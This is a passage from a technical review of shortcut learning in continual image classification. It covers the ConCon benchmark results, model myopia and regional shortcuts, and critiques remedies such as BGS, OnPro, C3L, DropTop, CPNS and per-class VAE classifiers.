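The rule "positive if any confounder is present" classifies every picture in the disjoint version correctly without referring to spheres or small cubes. It fails in the strict version because it labels the negative picture containing the metal cylinder as positive. If size and material vary independently with equal odds, only one in 256 sets of four objects has neither a metal nor a large object, so the rule would mislabel more than 99% of the negative pictures in the blue task.

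The strict version still allows more than one perfect solution. Let g mean that the true rule holds, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ mean that the picture contains a blue, metal or large object. A learned rule r that fits all three tasks has to satisfy

g ∧ (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃) ⇒ r ⇒ g ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "implies". In words, r must be positive when the true rule holds and at least one confounder is present. It may be positive without the true rule only if all three confounders are present.

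No negative training picture contains all three confounders, because each task's negative pictures leave out that task's confounder. The rule "sphere and small cube, or all three confounders" would therefore also classify every training picture correctly. By a rough count, it would misclassify about a third of the negative pictures in a test set without these restrictions, for an accuracy of about 80%. But this rule is the true rule with an alternative added, so Busch and colleagues expected joint training to find the simpler, true rule.

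### Joint training succeeds where sequential training fails

Each task had 6,000 training pictures. Busch and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on them in several ways, then tested it on unconfounded pictures, where only the true rule predicts the label. A network trained on unconfounded pictures reached 96.96% accuracy. The table shows the main results, averaged over five runs. The task 1 columns give accuracy on new pictures from task 1 after all training. GDumb trains a new network at each stage, using only the stored examples.

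| Training method | Disjoint, task 1 | Disjoint, unconfounded | Strict, task 1 | Strict, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.0% | 48.1% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| EWC | 50.1% | 47.7% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Replay, 100 stored examples | 100.0% | 50.1% | 54.6% | 51.0% |
| GDumb, 100 stored examples | 63.6% | 48.8% | 57.5% | 50.4% |
| Cumulative training | 100.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
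| Joint training | 100.0% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 95.7% |

In the disjoint version, all nine methods in the study scored between 47.7% and 50.4% on unconfounded pictures, where guessing gives 50%. Replay completely prevented forgetting on the first task, but the network retained a shortcut. After the second and third tasks, the networks labelled almost every unconfounded picture positive. Nearly all of these pictures contain a metal or large object, so the errors are consistent with the rule "positive if any confounder is present".

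In the strict version, joint training came close to the accuracy of a network trained without confounders. Cumulative training had the same pictures by the last task but scored 23 points lower than joint training. This gap is much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 5.8 points for cumulative training and 2.0 for joint training). Busch and colleagues call this insidious continual confounding, because the problem appears only when the tasks arrive in sequence.

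The low score for replay is less informative because the stored pictures may be too few to learn the true rule from. GDumb, which retrains from scratch each time, did no better with 100 stored examples and reached only 53.6% on pictures from the newest task. Cumulative and joint training are easier to compare because both had all the data.

The network's starting point could explain the difference. After the first task, a network that uses the blue rule correctly classifies all of that task's pictures and about half of those from the second, so it already fits about three quarters of the data when cumulative training adds the second task. It can correct the remaining errors by learning the true rule, or it can keep its shortcut and memorise the exceptions. The pictures it already fits well contribute little to further learning. In joint training, the contradictions between tasks are present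 from the start. Busch and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Their training curves show that cumulative training also overfitted. At the end, the network was right on 99.7% of the training pictures but on only 85.9–91.0% of new pictures from the three tasks, where the confounders still predicted the label. Joint training reached 98.2–99.2% on these new pictures. About ten points of the gap between the two methods therefore appear even when the confounders predict the label, and the other 13 only when they stop doing so. This division is approximate, because a network that memorises the exceptions to a shortcut will also make mistakes on new pictures from the same tasks. The study did not include a control trained in three stages on unconfounded data, which would have shown how much staged training reduces accuracy without any confounder.

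### What the result means for cumulative training as a benchmark

Researchers often treat cumulative training as an upper bound for continual learning, because it amounts to replay with unlimited memory, but ConCon is a counterexample. On its strict version, a method that matched cumulative training would still score 23 points below joint training from a fresh start on the same pictures. Lesort had recommended replay as a remedy for local spurious features because it imitates training on all the tasks at once. The ConCon result suggests that replaying old data may not be enough if the network keeps the weights it learned from the first task alone. A fair comparison should therefore include joint training from a fresh start as well as cumulative training.

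Joint training does not give an upper bound on the network's accuracy. In the disjoint version, the jointly trained network scored 50.0% on unconfounded pictures, although the same network could learn the true rule from suitable data.

The gap between joint and cumulative training also depended on the model. Busch and colleagues tested a second system that first converts each picture into a list of objects and their properties, then classifies that list. On the strict version, it scored almost the same with joint training (70.8%) as with cumulative training (69.9%). However, it was a weaker learner overall, reaching only 80.3% when trained on unconfounded pictures.

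Three synthetic tasks cannot show how common the effect is in practice. Each ConCon confounder is perfectly reliable within its task, whereas real cues have exceptions that push a network towards the core feature from the start. The confounders are also simple properties of single objects, while the true rule requires a combination of two. Longer sequences, weaker cues or a core feature that is easier to learn could change the result.

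Gu and Shi suggested, after a test with a magenta patch, that earlier training may even make a network less susceptible to a new shortcut. Their evidence is weak, because the network trained from scratch hardly used the patch either. It scored two points higher with the patch visible than with it covered, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.3 points between its runs with the patch covered.

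### Model myopia

In *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) propose a related explanation for failures in online continual learning, where data arrive as a stream and the model sees each example only once. They attribute these failures to "model myopia", in which the classifier comes to rely on a few features that suit the current task but can't separate its classes from those that arrive later.

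Wang and colleagues' main example is a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, without replay. Its precision on cars fell from 0.95 to nearly 0 during the fifth task, when it began to label cars as trucks. They argue that forgetting should be gradual, so this abrupt change must have another cause. They suggest that the features the network had used to identify cars, such as their shape and background, also fitted trucks.

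Ordinary training can also produce an abrupt change, because each step changes the last layer's weights in proportion to the network's error. When trucks first appear, the network classifies many of them as cars, so the errors are large. Training on each misclassified truck lowers the car weights for wheels and the picture's other features, and no new car pictures arrive to raise them again. An abrupt change could therefore still come from interference by the new task, which is the usual explanation of forgetting.

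Wang and colleagues also measured how evenly a class's weights in the last layer are spread over the features:

s(w) = (average of |wᵢ|) / (largest |wᵢ|)

If four weights are all 1, s is 1. If one is 1 and the others are 0.1, s falls to 0.325, so a lower s means sparser weights. For the CIFAR-10 class they plotted, s fell as new tasks arrived. The average size of the weights also fell, but the class confusion appeared only late in training, so they argue that shrinking weights cannot be the whole explanation.

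Sparse weights do not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. A classifier that relied on a single unit for the shape of a car would have very sparse weights and no shortcut. Several shortcuts could also go with even weights, if the classifier spread them over road, sky and traffic signs. The measure also does not show what each unit responds to. The researchers would have had to change a cue in the pictures to test for a shortcut, and they did not.

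Two other results support the narrower claim that the last layer contributes to the failures. A nearest-mean classifier using the same network's features was less biased towards the newest classes. Adding a penalty on sparse weights to a replay method raised its accuracy, averaged over training, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. The penalty lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on CLEAR100, where the classes stay the same and the pictures change over time. This pattern is consistent with difficulty separating old classes from new ones, but the gains are small, and fixing sparsity does not necessarily remove a shortcut.

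Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in online learning, but they acknowledge that it applies to each task separately, not to streams of disjoint tasks, so it can't explain why a network confuses a car from one task with a truck from another. Seeing each example only once is a separate handicap. When the researchers mixed all the CIFAR-100 classes into a single stream, removing the sequence of tasks, a network trained from scratch still had an average accuracy below 10%.

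### Evidence from natural images

Two studies from 2026 look for similar problems in photographs. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that freeze the old feature extractors and add a new one for each task. Freezing stops the old extractors from forgetting, but it also stops them from learning details that became important only later. If a bird's wing colour was enough to identify it in the first task, the first extractor may never learn the shape of its beak.

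Heatmaps for such a model, trained on photographs of 200 bird species, concentrated on a few small regions, with different body parts highlighted in different tasks. The model also mistook old species for new ones more often when they shared more attributes. Both findings fit the idea that the model learns only a few distinguishing features from each task. However, similar species are harder to tell apart under any kind of training. A wing or a beak is also part of the bird, so a feature based on one can be too narrow for later tasks without being spurious.

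Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Regional Shortcuts for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, study networks that first learn many classes from plentiful data, then new ones from a few examples each. They used 60 initial and 40 later classes from miniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. When the feature extractor was frozen after the first stage, the model misclassified many pictures of new classes as old ones. In one case it labelled corn as an ant, and the heatmap highlighted an ant-like insect on the corn.

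The researchers trace this to the first stage, where a few small regions were enough to classify most pictures correctly. The network responded weakly to the rest of the image, including patterns that would later have helped it recognise corn. They call this reliance on a few regions a regional shortcut, and support their explanation with a proof that training shifts weight towards the most distinctive regions. The proof assumes that this shift never favours a competing class, so it does not cover regions that are both distinctive and misleading.

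Neither study edits the highlighted regions to find out whether the predictions depend on them. Erasing the insect and checking whether the label changes from "ant" to "corn" would test the explanation for that picture. To show that the sequence caused the error, the researchers would also need to train a network jointly on ants and corn and test it on the same edited and unedited pictures.

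## Reducing shortcuts during incremental training

Developers who update a classifier often no longer have the earlier data, so they cannot train jointly on old and new images. Researchers have therefore designed remedies that store only a small set of old images, or none.

| Method | What it keeps from earlier tasks | What the developer must know about the cue | What it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
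| Balanced greedy sampling (BGS) | A few images per class | Its value in every image considered for storage | Use of a cue, such as colour, that went with the label in some tasks |
| OnPro | 100 to 5,000 images | Nothing | Simple features, such as sky, that cannot separate later classes |
| C3L | 1,000 images, with masks and heatmaps | Nothing, but it needs a list of each class's real features | Drift of the network's evidence from the object to the background |
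| DropTop | 200 to 2,000 images | Nothing | Features that respond to current and later classes alike, such as legs |
| CPNS | Frozen old networks and, in its full version, images | Nothing | Reliance on too few features to tell similar classes apart |
| Generative classifier | One model per class and no images | Nothing | Forgetting (its designers did not set out to reduce shortcuts) |

The last column shows that researchers use "shortcut" for different things. Lee and colleagues, who designed BGS, mean a cue that correlates with the label in one task's training data and misleads the network once that correlation changes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning*, mean any feature that responds strongly both to the current classes and to images the network has not seen. If the first task is to tell dogs from birds, a dog's legs are a shortcut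 in this second sense, because later tasks may include other animals with similar legs. A classifier that only ever had to separate dogs from birds could use the legs safely, because they are part of the dog wherever it is photographed.

The two kinds of shortcut need different tests. Researchers can test whether a network relies on the sky by changing the sky and leaving the bird alone, but they have to compare the network with a jointly trained one to find out whether it learned legs only because of the order of the tasks. Most of these studies instead report accuracy on all the classes learned so far, which can rise because a network forgets less, even if it relies on the background as much as before. Gu and Shi make the same objection to the standard measures of continual learning, and add that a spurious cue can speed up learning.

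### Retraining the last layer on a balanced memory

BGS combines two existing methods. Like GDumb, it fills a small memory evenly as images arrive, and like DFR, it retrains only the last layer:

1. Train on the tasks in order with any continual-learning method.
2. Meanwhile, store the same number of images for every combination of class and cue. With 100 classes and room for 2,000 images, that means ten colour and ten greyscale pictures of each class.
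3. After the last task, freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer on the stored images.

Lee and colleagues tested BGS on the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100S, each with a randomly chosen strength of colour bias. The table shows average accuracy and BMR, the share of correct answers that become wrong when only the colour changes. BGS used 2,000 stored images.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with BGS | BMR | BMR with BGS |
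|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.5% | 47.4% | 52.0% | 30.4% |
| EWC | 35.6% | 49.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |
| LwF | 59.6% | 66.9% | 28.0% | 16.8% |
| Replay, 2,000 images | 60.8% | 65.0% | 25.5% | 17.6% |

The replay comparison is the fairest, because both versions had the same amount of memory. The other three methods stored no images without BGS, so BGS also gave them 2,000 extra images to learn from. Each task in this test has its own last layer, which fits less well once later tasks have changed the layers below. Retraining repairs that mismatch whether or not the memory balances the colours. A control with a memory balanced only by class would separate this benefit from the effect of balancing the colours.

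The gains were smaller on eight CelebA tasks, where the cue was gender. With replay and 640 stored images, the average accuracy gap between men and women fell from 37.5 to 30.5 points, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.0%. With plain fine-tuning and with EWC, the gap fell by about four points, which is less than the variation between runs. Combining EWC with group DRO reduced the gap further, to 21.8 points, but accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 80.2% for EWC alone.

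Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the layers below may still encode the bias. BGS corrects the network only after the last task, so a shortcut can influence everything the network learns before then. It also needs cue labels, so Lee and colleagues could not run it on Split ImageNet-100, where nobody had labelled the watermarks in the training pictures.

Even with labels, some groups may have no examples. In the disjoint version of ConCon, where all the methods that Busch and colleagues tested stayed near chance, no negative picture contains a blue, metal or large object. The training data therefore has no examples to fill that part of a balanced memory.

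### Prototypes instead of an old model's answers

Wei, Ye and colleagues (2023) propose OnPro, a method for online continual learning, in which a network passes through the data only once. Their paper, *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning*, argues that shortcuts are the main reason such networks generalise badly. In its example, a network learns to tell aeroplanes from cats by blue sky and green grass. When birds and deer are added as classes, sky and grass no longer identify a single class, and the network has to replace what it had learned.

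OnPro is built on prototypes. A prototype is the average feature vector of a class's images in the current batch, the small set of images that the network processes together. Each training step works as follows:

1. Combine ten new images with 64 stored ones, and make altered copies of all of them by cropping, flipping, rotating or removing colour.
2. Compute a prototype pᵢ for each class i from the images, and a second one, p̂ᵢ, from the altered copies.
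3. Adjust the network so that the two prototypes of a class become more similar and those of different classes less similar.
4. Find the pairs of old classes whose prototypes are closest together. In the next step, blend more stored images from these pairs, so that the network practises on the classes it is most likely to confuse.

For the third part, OnPro minimises

loss = −average over i of ln [ e^(pᵢ·p̂ᵢ/τ) / ( Σⱼ e^(pᵢ·p̂ⱼ/τ) + Σ_{j≠i} e^(pᵢ·pⱼ/τ) ) ]

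The products measure similarity, with a maximum of 1, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Suppose there are two classes and each prototype has a similarity of 0.9 to its altered version. The loss is 0.34 if each prototype's similarity to the other class's prototypes is 0.1, and 0.97 if that similarity is 0.8.

Averaging removes details that vary within a class, such as the markings on one aeroplane, but it keeps the sky if every aeroplane in the batch has blue sky behind it. Removing colour from some copies makes blue a less useful cue. Nothing else in the method distinguishes the aeroplane from its usual background.

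OnPro had the highest accuracy of the 14 methods compared. On CIFAR-10 it scored 57.8% with 100 stored images, ten points more than the next best method, and 72.6% with 500, a lead of 2.5 points. Part of its advantage over weaker methods comes from the rotated copies, which raised the accuracy of ordinary replay with 500 images from 26.0% to 42.8%. The evidence on shortcuts consists of heatmaps of training pictures. With ordinary replay, the network responded to the sky behind both aeroplanes and birds, while OnPro's heatmaps centred on the objects. Wei and colleagues did not test whether editing the sky changed the network's answers.

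They also warn against distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs. They argue that imitation passes on any oversimplified features the old network learned. When Wei and colleagues added distillation to ordinary replay on CIFAR-10, accuracy with 500 stored images fell from 26.0% to 17.6%. A network that recognised only the two classes of the last task could score up to 20%, so the distilled network had gained little from the stored images.

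Shortcuts may not have caused the drop. An old network that has seen each image only once may be a poor teacher because it is often wrong, whatever features it uses. Distillation does not always ruin replay. In the same study, DER++, which also distils, scored 50.9% with 500 images, although the additional altered copies of the images it used may explain that score.

### Describing the object instead of copying old heatmaps

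Storing explanations can preserve a shortcut in much the same way. Some continual-learning methods save the old network's heatmap for each stored image and penalise later changes to it. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* points out that if the old network was already looking at the background, the saved heatmap makes the background the target for every later task. Its remedy, C3L, takes the target from outside the network:

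1. Ask a language model for visible features of each class, such as a curved beak.
2. Use an image-segmentation model to mark those features in the stored images.
3. During later tasks, penalise the network if the marked regions contribute too little to its answer.
4. Also penalise changes in the pattern of evidence across the background, but let its total amount shrink.

The designers expect background evidence to shrink because LRP, the heatmap method they use, divides a roughly fixed total relevance score between image regions. They treat this as a hypothesis because the total can vary somewhat and regions can also count as evidence against a class.

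On a version of ImageNet-100 with noise as the cue, C3L's overall accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 51.4% for BGS and 31.5% for a method that preserves old heatmaps. On skin photographs, where the cue was skin tone, the figures were 60.5%, 56.9% and 38.7%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often changing the cue would change the network's answer. C3L's heatmaps also matched the outlines of birds better, but this is weaker evidence because C3L trains the network to produce heatmaps that cover the object. A feature list can't separate the object from a cue that lies on it, such as skin tone.

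### Hiding the most active regions

DropTop, the method of Kim and colleagues, needs neither cue labels nor a description of the object. It assumes that shortcuts are easy to learn and therefore produce the strongest activations. It works alongside any replay method:

1. Multiply the first layer's output, position by position, by an enlarged copy of the last layer's output, and average over the layer's channels. This gives an activity score for each position in the image.
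2. Set the first layer's output to zero at the most active κ% of positions, so that later layers cannot use them. Do this only in training.
3. Switch every three training steps between a smaller and a larger κ (0.9 times the current value, or the current value divided by 0.9). Record how much the loss on a class's stored images falls each time.
4. After ten measurements of each, keep the value that lowered the loss more, if the difference is statistically significant. Each class has its own κ.

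In the main experiments, DropTop always hides 5% of the positions. If κ is lower than that, it picks the rest at random.

Kim and colleagues report relative gains of up to 10.4% in accuracy and relative reductions of up to 63.2% in forgetting. The largest accuracy gain was from 32.1% to 35.4%. The largest reduction in forgetting, from 9.9 to 3.7 points, was with a pre-trained vision transformer. Averaged over five replay methods trained from scratch, accuracy rose by 5.3% and forgetting fell by 6.5%, also in relative terms.

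The DropTop control experiments partly support the assumption about activation, because the results depended on which positions were hidden. On test pictures without backgrounds or with altered textures, the five replay methods averaged about 34.3% with nothing hidden, 33.6% with random positions hidden, 35.8% with a fixed share of the most active positions hidden, and 36.4% with the full method.

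But strong activation shows only that a network responds to a region. In a network that recognised birds perfectly by their heads, the heads would be among the most active regions, and hiding them would force it to learn other parts of the bird. That could raise accuracy without removing any shortcut. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the active regions contain both shortcuts and genuine features, so they adjust κ. The adjustment, though, favours whichever value lowers the loss on stored training images. If those images contain the shortcut cue, hiding it may raise the loss, and DropTop would then hide less.

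A better test of how much a network relies on the background is how much accuracy it loses when the background is removed. For the same five methods, DropTop raised average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures from 41.9% to 43.8%, and on pictures without backgrounds from 32.6% to 34.7%. Removing the background therefore lowered accuracy by 9.4 points without DropTop and 9.1 with it. Altering textures lowered it by 5.9 points without DropTop and 6.1 with it. The networks became more accurate in general, but there is little sign that they relied less on the background or on texture. For one of the two pre-trained transformers, DropTop reduced the drop in accuracy from removing backgrounds more clearly, from 5.3 to 4.0 points.

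### Completing what frozen networks missed

Expansion methods, which freeze old feature extractors and add new ones, need a different remedy. Zhang and colleagues argue that an old extractor may not capture attributes that later tasks need, because little training signal remains once a few cues separate the classes by large margins. Freezing the extractor makes these gaps permanent, and no classifier placed on top can recover information missing from the features.

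The new extractor could supply the missing information, since it also processes the stored images of old classes. But many expansion methods reward it for differing from the old extractors. It may then avoid learning attributes that old and new bird classes share, even though small differences in those attributes often separate similar species.

CPNS adds a penalty that discourages the new extractor from stopping at a few cues. It uses counterfactual features, which are altered versions of an image's feature vector c:

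1. Find the competing class whose examples lie closest to c.
2. Search for a small change δ that moves c towards that class, by taking three gradient steps to reduce ‖δ‖² + [softplus(r − τ)]². Here r is the distance from c + δ to the second-nearest example of the competing class, τ is a threshold, and softplus(u) is ln(1 + e^u).
3. Train the network to give the correct label for c but not for c + δ.
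4. Do this only among the new task's classes for the first 100 passes through the data. Then add comparisons between old and new classes, changing only the new extractor's features and leaving the frozen ones alone.

The penalty in the third step is

φ(−m(c)) + φ(m(c + δ)), with φ(v) = ln(1 + e^v) / ln 2

Suppose the original features give a margin of 3. The two-class cross-entropy loss is then only 0.05, so ordinary training has almost stopped. If the altered features still give the correct label a margin of 2, the CPNS penalty is 3.14, so the network has to keep learning what distinguishes the two classes. If their margin falls to −2, the penalty drops to 0.25.

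CPNS raised final accuracy for all four expansion methods in the study, by 0.65 to 2.42 points on CIFAR-100 and two sizes of ImageNet, and by an average of 2.56 points on collections of similar birds, flowers and foods. On CIFAR-100, the gain in accuracy averaged over the sequence depended on the delay in the fourth step. This accuracy was 75.4% without CPNS, 75.2% with both comparisons from the start and 77.1% with the delay. CPNS adds about a quarter to the training time. It also needs stored images to compare old and new classes, and with a fixed memory, each old class has fewer stored images as new classes arrive.

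In the revised version of the study, Zhang and colleagues directly tested reliance on the background. They cut out birds of 200 species and gave each species a usual background of forest, grassland or water, which appeared in 90% of its training pictures. They then tested the same birds on their usual background and on the other two.

| Method | Usual background | Other backgrounds | Loss, points |
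|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 57.5% | 48.6% | 8.9 |
| DER with CPNS | 59.2% | 53.5% | 5.7 |
| BitFea | 58.4% | 51.5% | 6.9 |
| BitFea with CPNS | 60.1% | 55.5% | 4.6 |

DER here is an expansion method, not the replay method DER++. CPNS reduced the loss by about a third for all four expansion methods. This is much better evidence of reduced shortcut use than a higher benchmark score, because only the background changed. However, most of the reliance on shortcuts remained. Without a jointly trained network for comparison, the test can't show how much of it came from learning the tasks in sequence.

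A second experiment masked the body parts that heatmaps ranked as most important. Masking the top-ranked part lowered DER's score by 12.4 points without CPNS and 9.1 points with it. A network with CPNS therefore depends less on any single part, which helps when a later species shares that part. But a bird's head is not a spurious feature, so this result concerns incomplete learning of the object. CPNS does not distinguish incomplete learning from reliance on spurious features, since a change in the feature vector need not correspond to a change in the beak or the background.

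### Learning each class separately

All the methods so far train a discriminative classifier. A generative classifier can learn each class without comparing it with any other. van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, train a separate variational autoencoder (VAE) for every class. A VAE consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code. The method works as follows:

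1. When a class arrives, train a new VAE on its images alone.
2. To classify an image x, have each class's encoder propose S codes z.
3. Estimate the image's probability under class y by averaging p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) over these codes. Here p(x | z) measures how well the decoder reproduces the image, p(z) is the code's probability before the model sees the image, and q(z | x) is its probability according to the encoder. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder's preference for some codes over others.
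4. Choose the class with the highest estimate, if all classes are equally common.

The table compares the result with other methods that store no images. SLDA adapts linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, to data that arrive in sequence.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 18.6% | 8.5% | 18.6% |
| SLDA | 38.4% | 44.5% | 70.8% |
| One VAE per class | 56.0% | 49.6% | 70.8% |
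| Joint training, discriminative | 82.1% | 54.1% | 71.9% |

All the methods started from pre-trained layers on CIFAR-100 and CORe50. On CIFAR-10, where they did not, the VAEs were still 26 points behind joint training. Classification also takes a lot of computation, since these results used 10,000 codes per class for each image. With a single code per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.9%.

Training a separate model for each class prevents the models from learning features merely because they separate one class from another. The cat model, for example, is never trained on cars, so it cannot learn fur merely because fur separates cats from cars. The order of the classes also makes no difference to the final classifier, so learning them in sequence cannot create a shortcut that learning them together would avoid. This holds only when each class arrives once. If the same classes return with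 different cues, as in ConCon, the developer has to update the old models, which can make them forget what they learned earlier.

Separate training does not remove spurious correlations from the data. A model trained only on red cars learns that cars are red, and may give a white car a low probability. Backgrounds could also strongly influence the model, because it has to account for every pixel.

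The CORe50 benchmark is a limited source of evidence about backgrounds. It contains videos of 50 objects in 11 settings, and van de Ven and colleagues trained on eight settings and tested on the other three. The VAEs did no better in the new settings than SLDA or joint discriminative training. But all three methods used features from the same frozen network, and without a test in the familiar settings, we can't tell how much accuracy fell in the new ones.

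*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) repeated the idea with newer image generators, including a diffusion model. It split ten ImageNet classes into two tasks and trained a separate generator on each class. The generative classifiers kept their accuracy on the first task, while a discriminative network forgot that task. This small experiment measured forgetting but did not vary a shortcut cue. The evidence that generative classifiers resist shortcuts still comes from models trained on all their data at once, such as the diffusion classifiers of Li, Kumar and Pathak.
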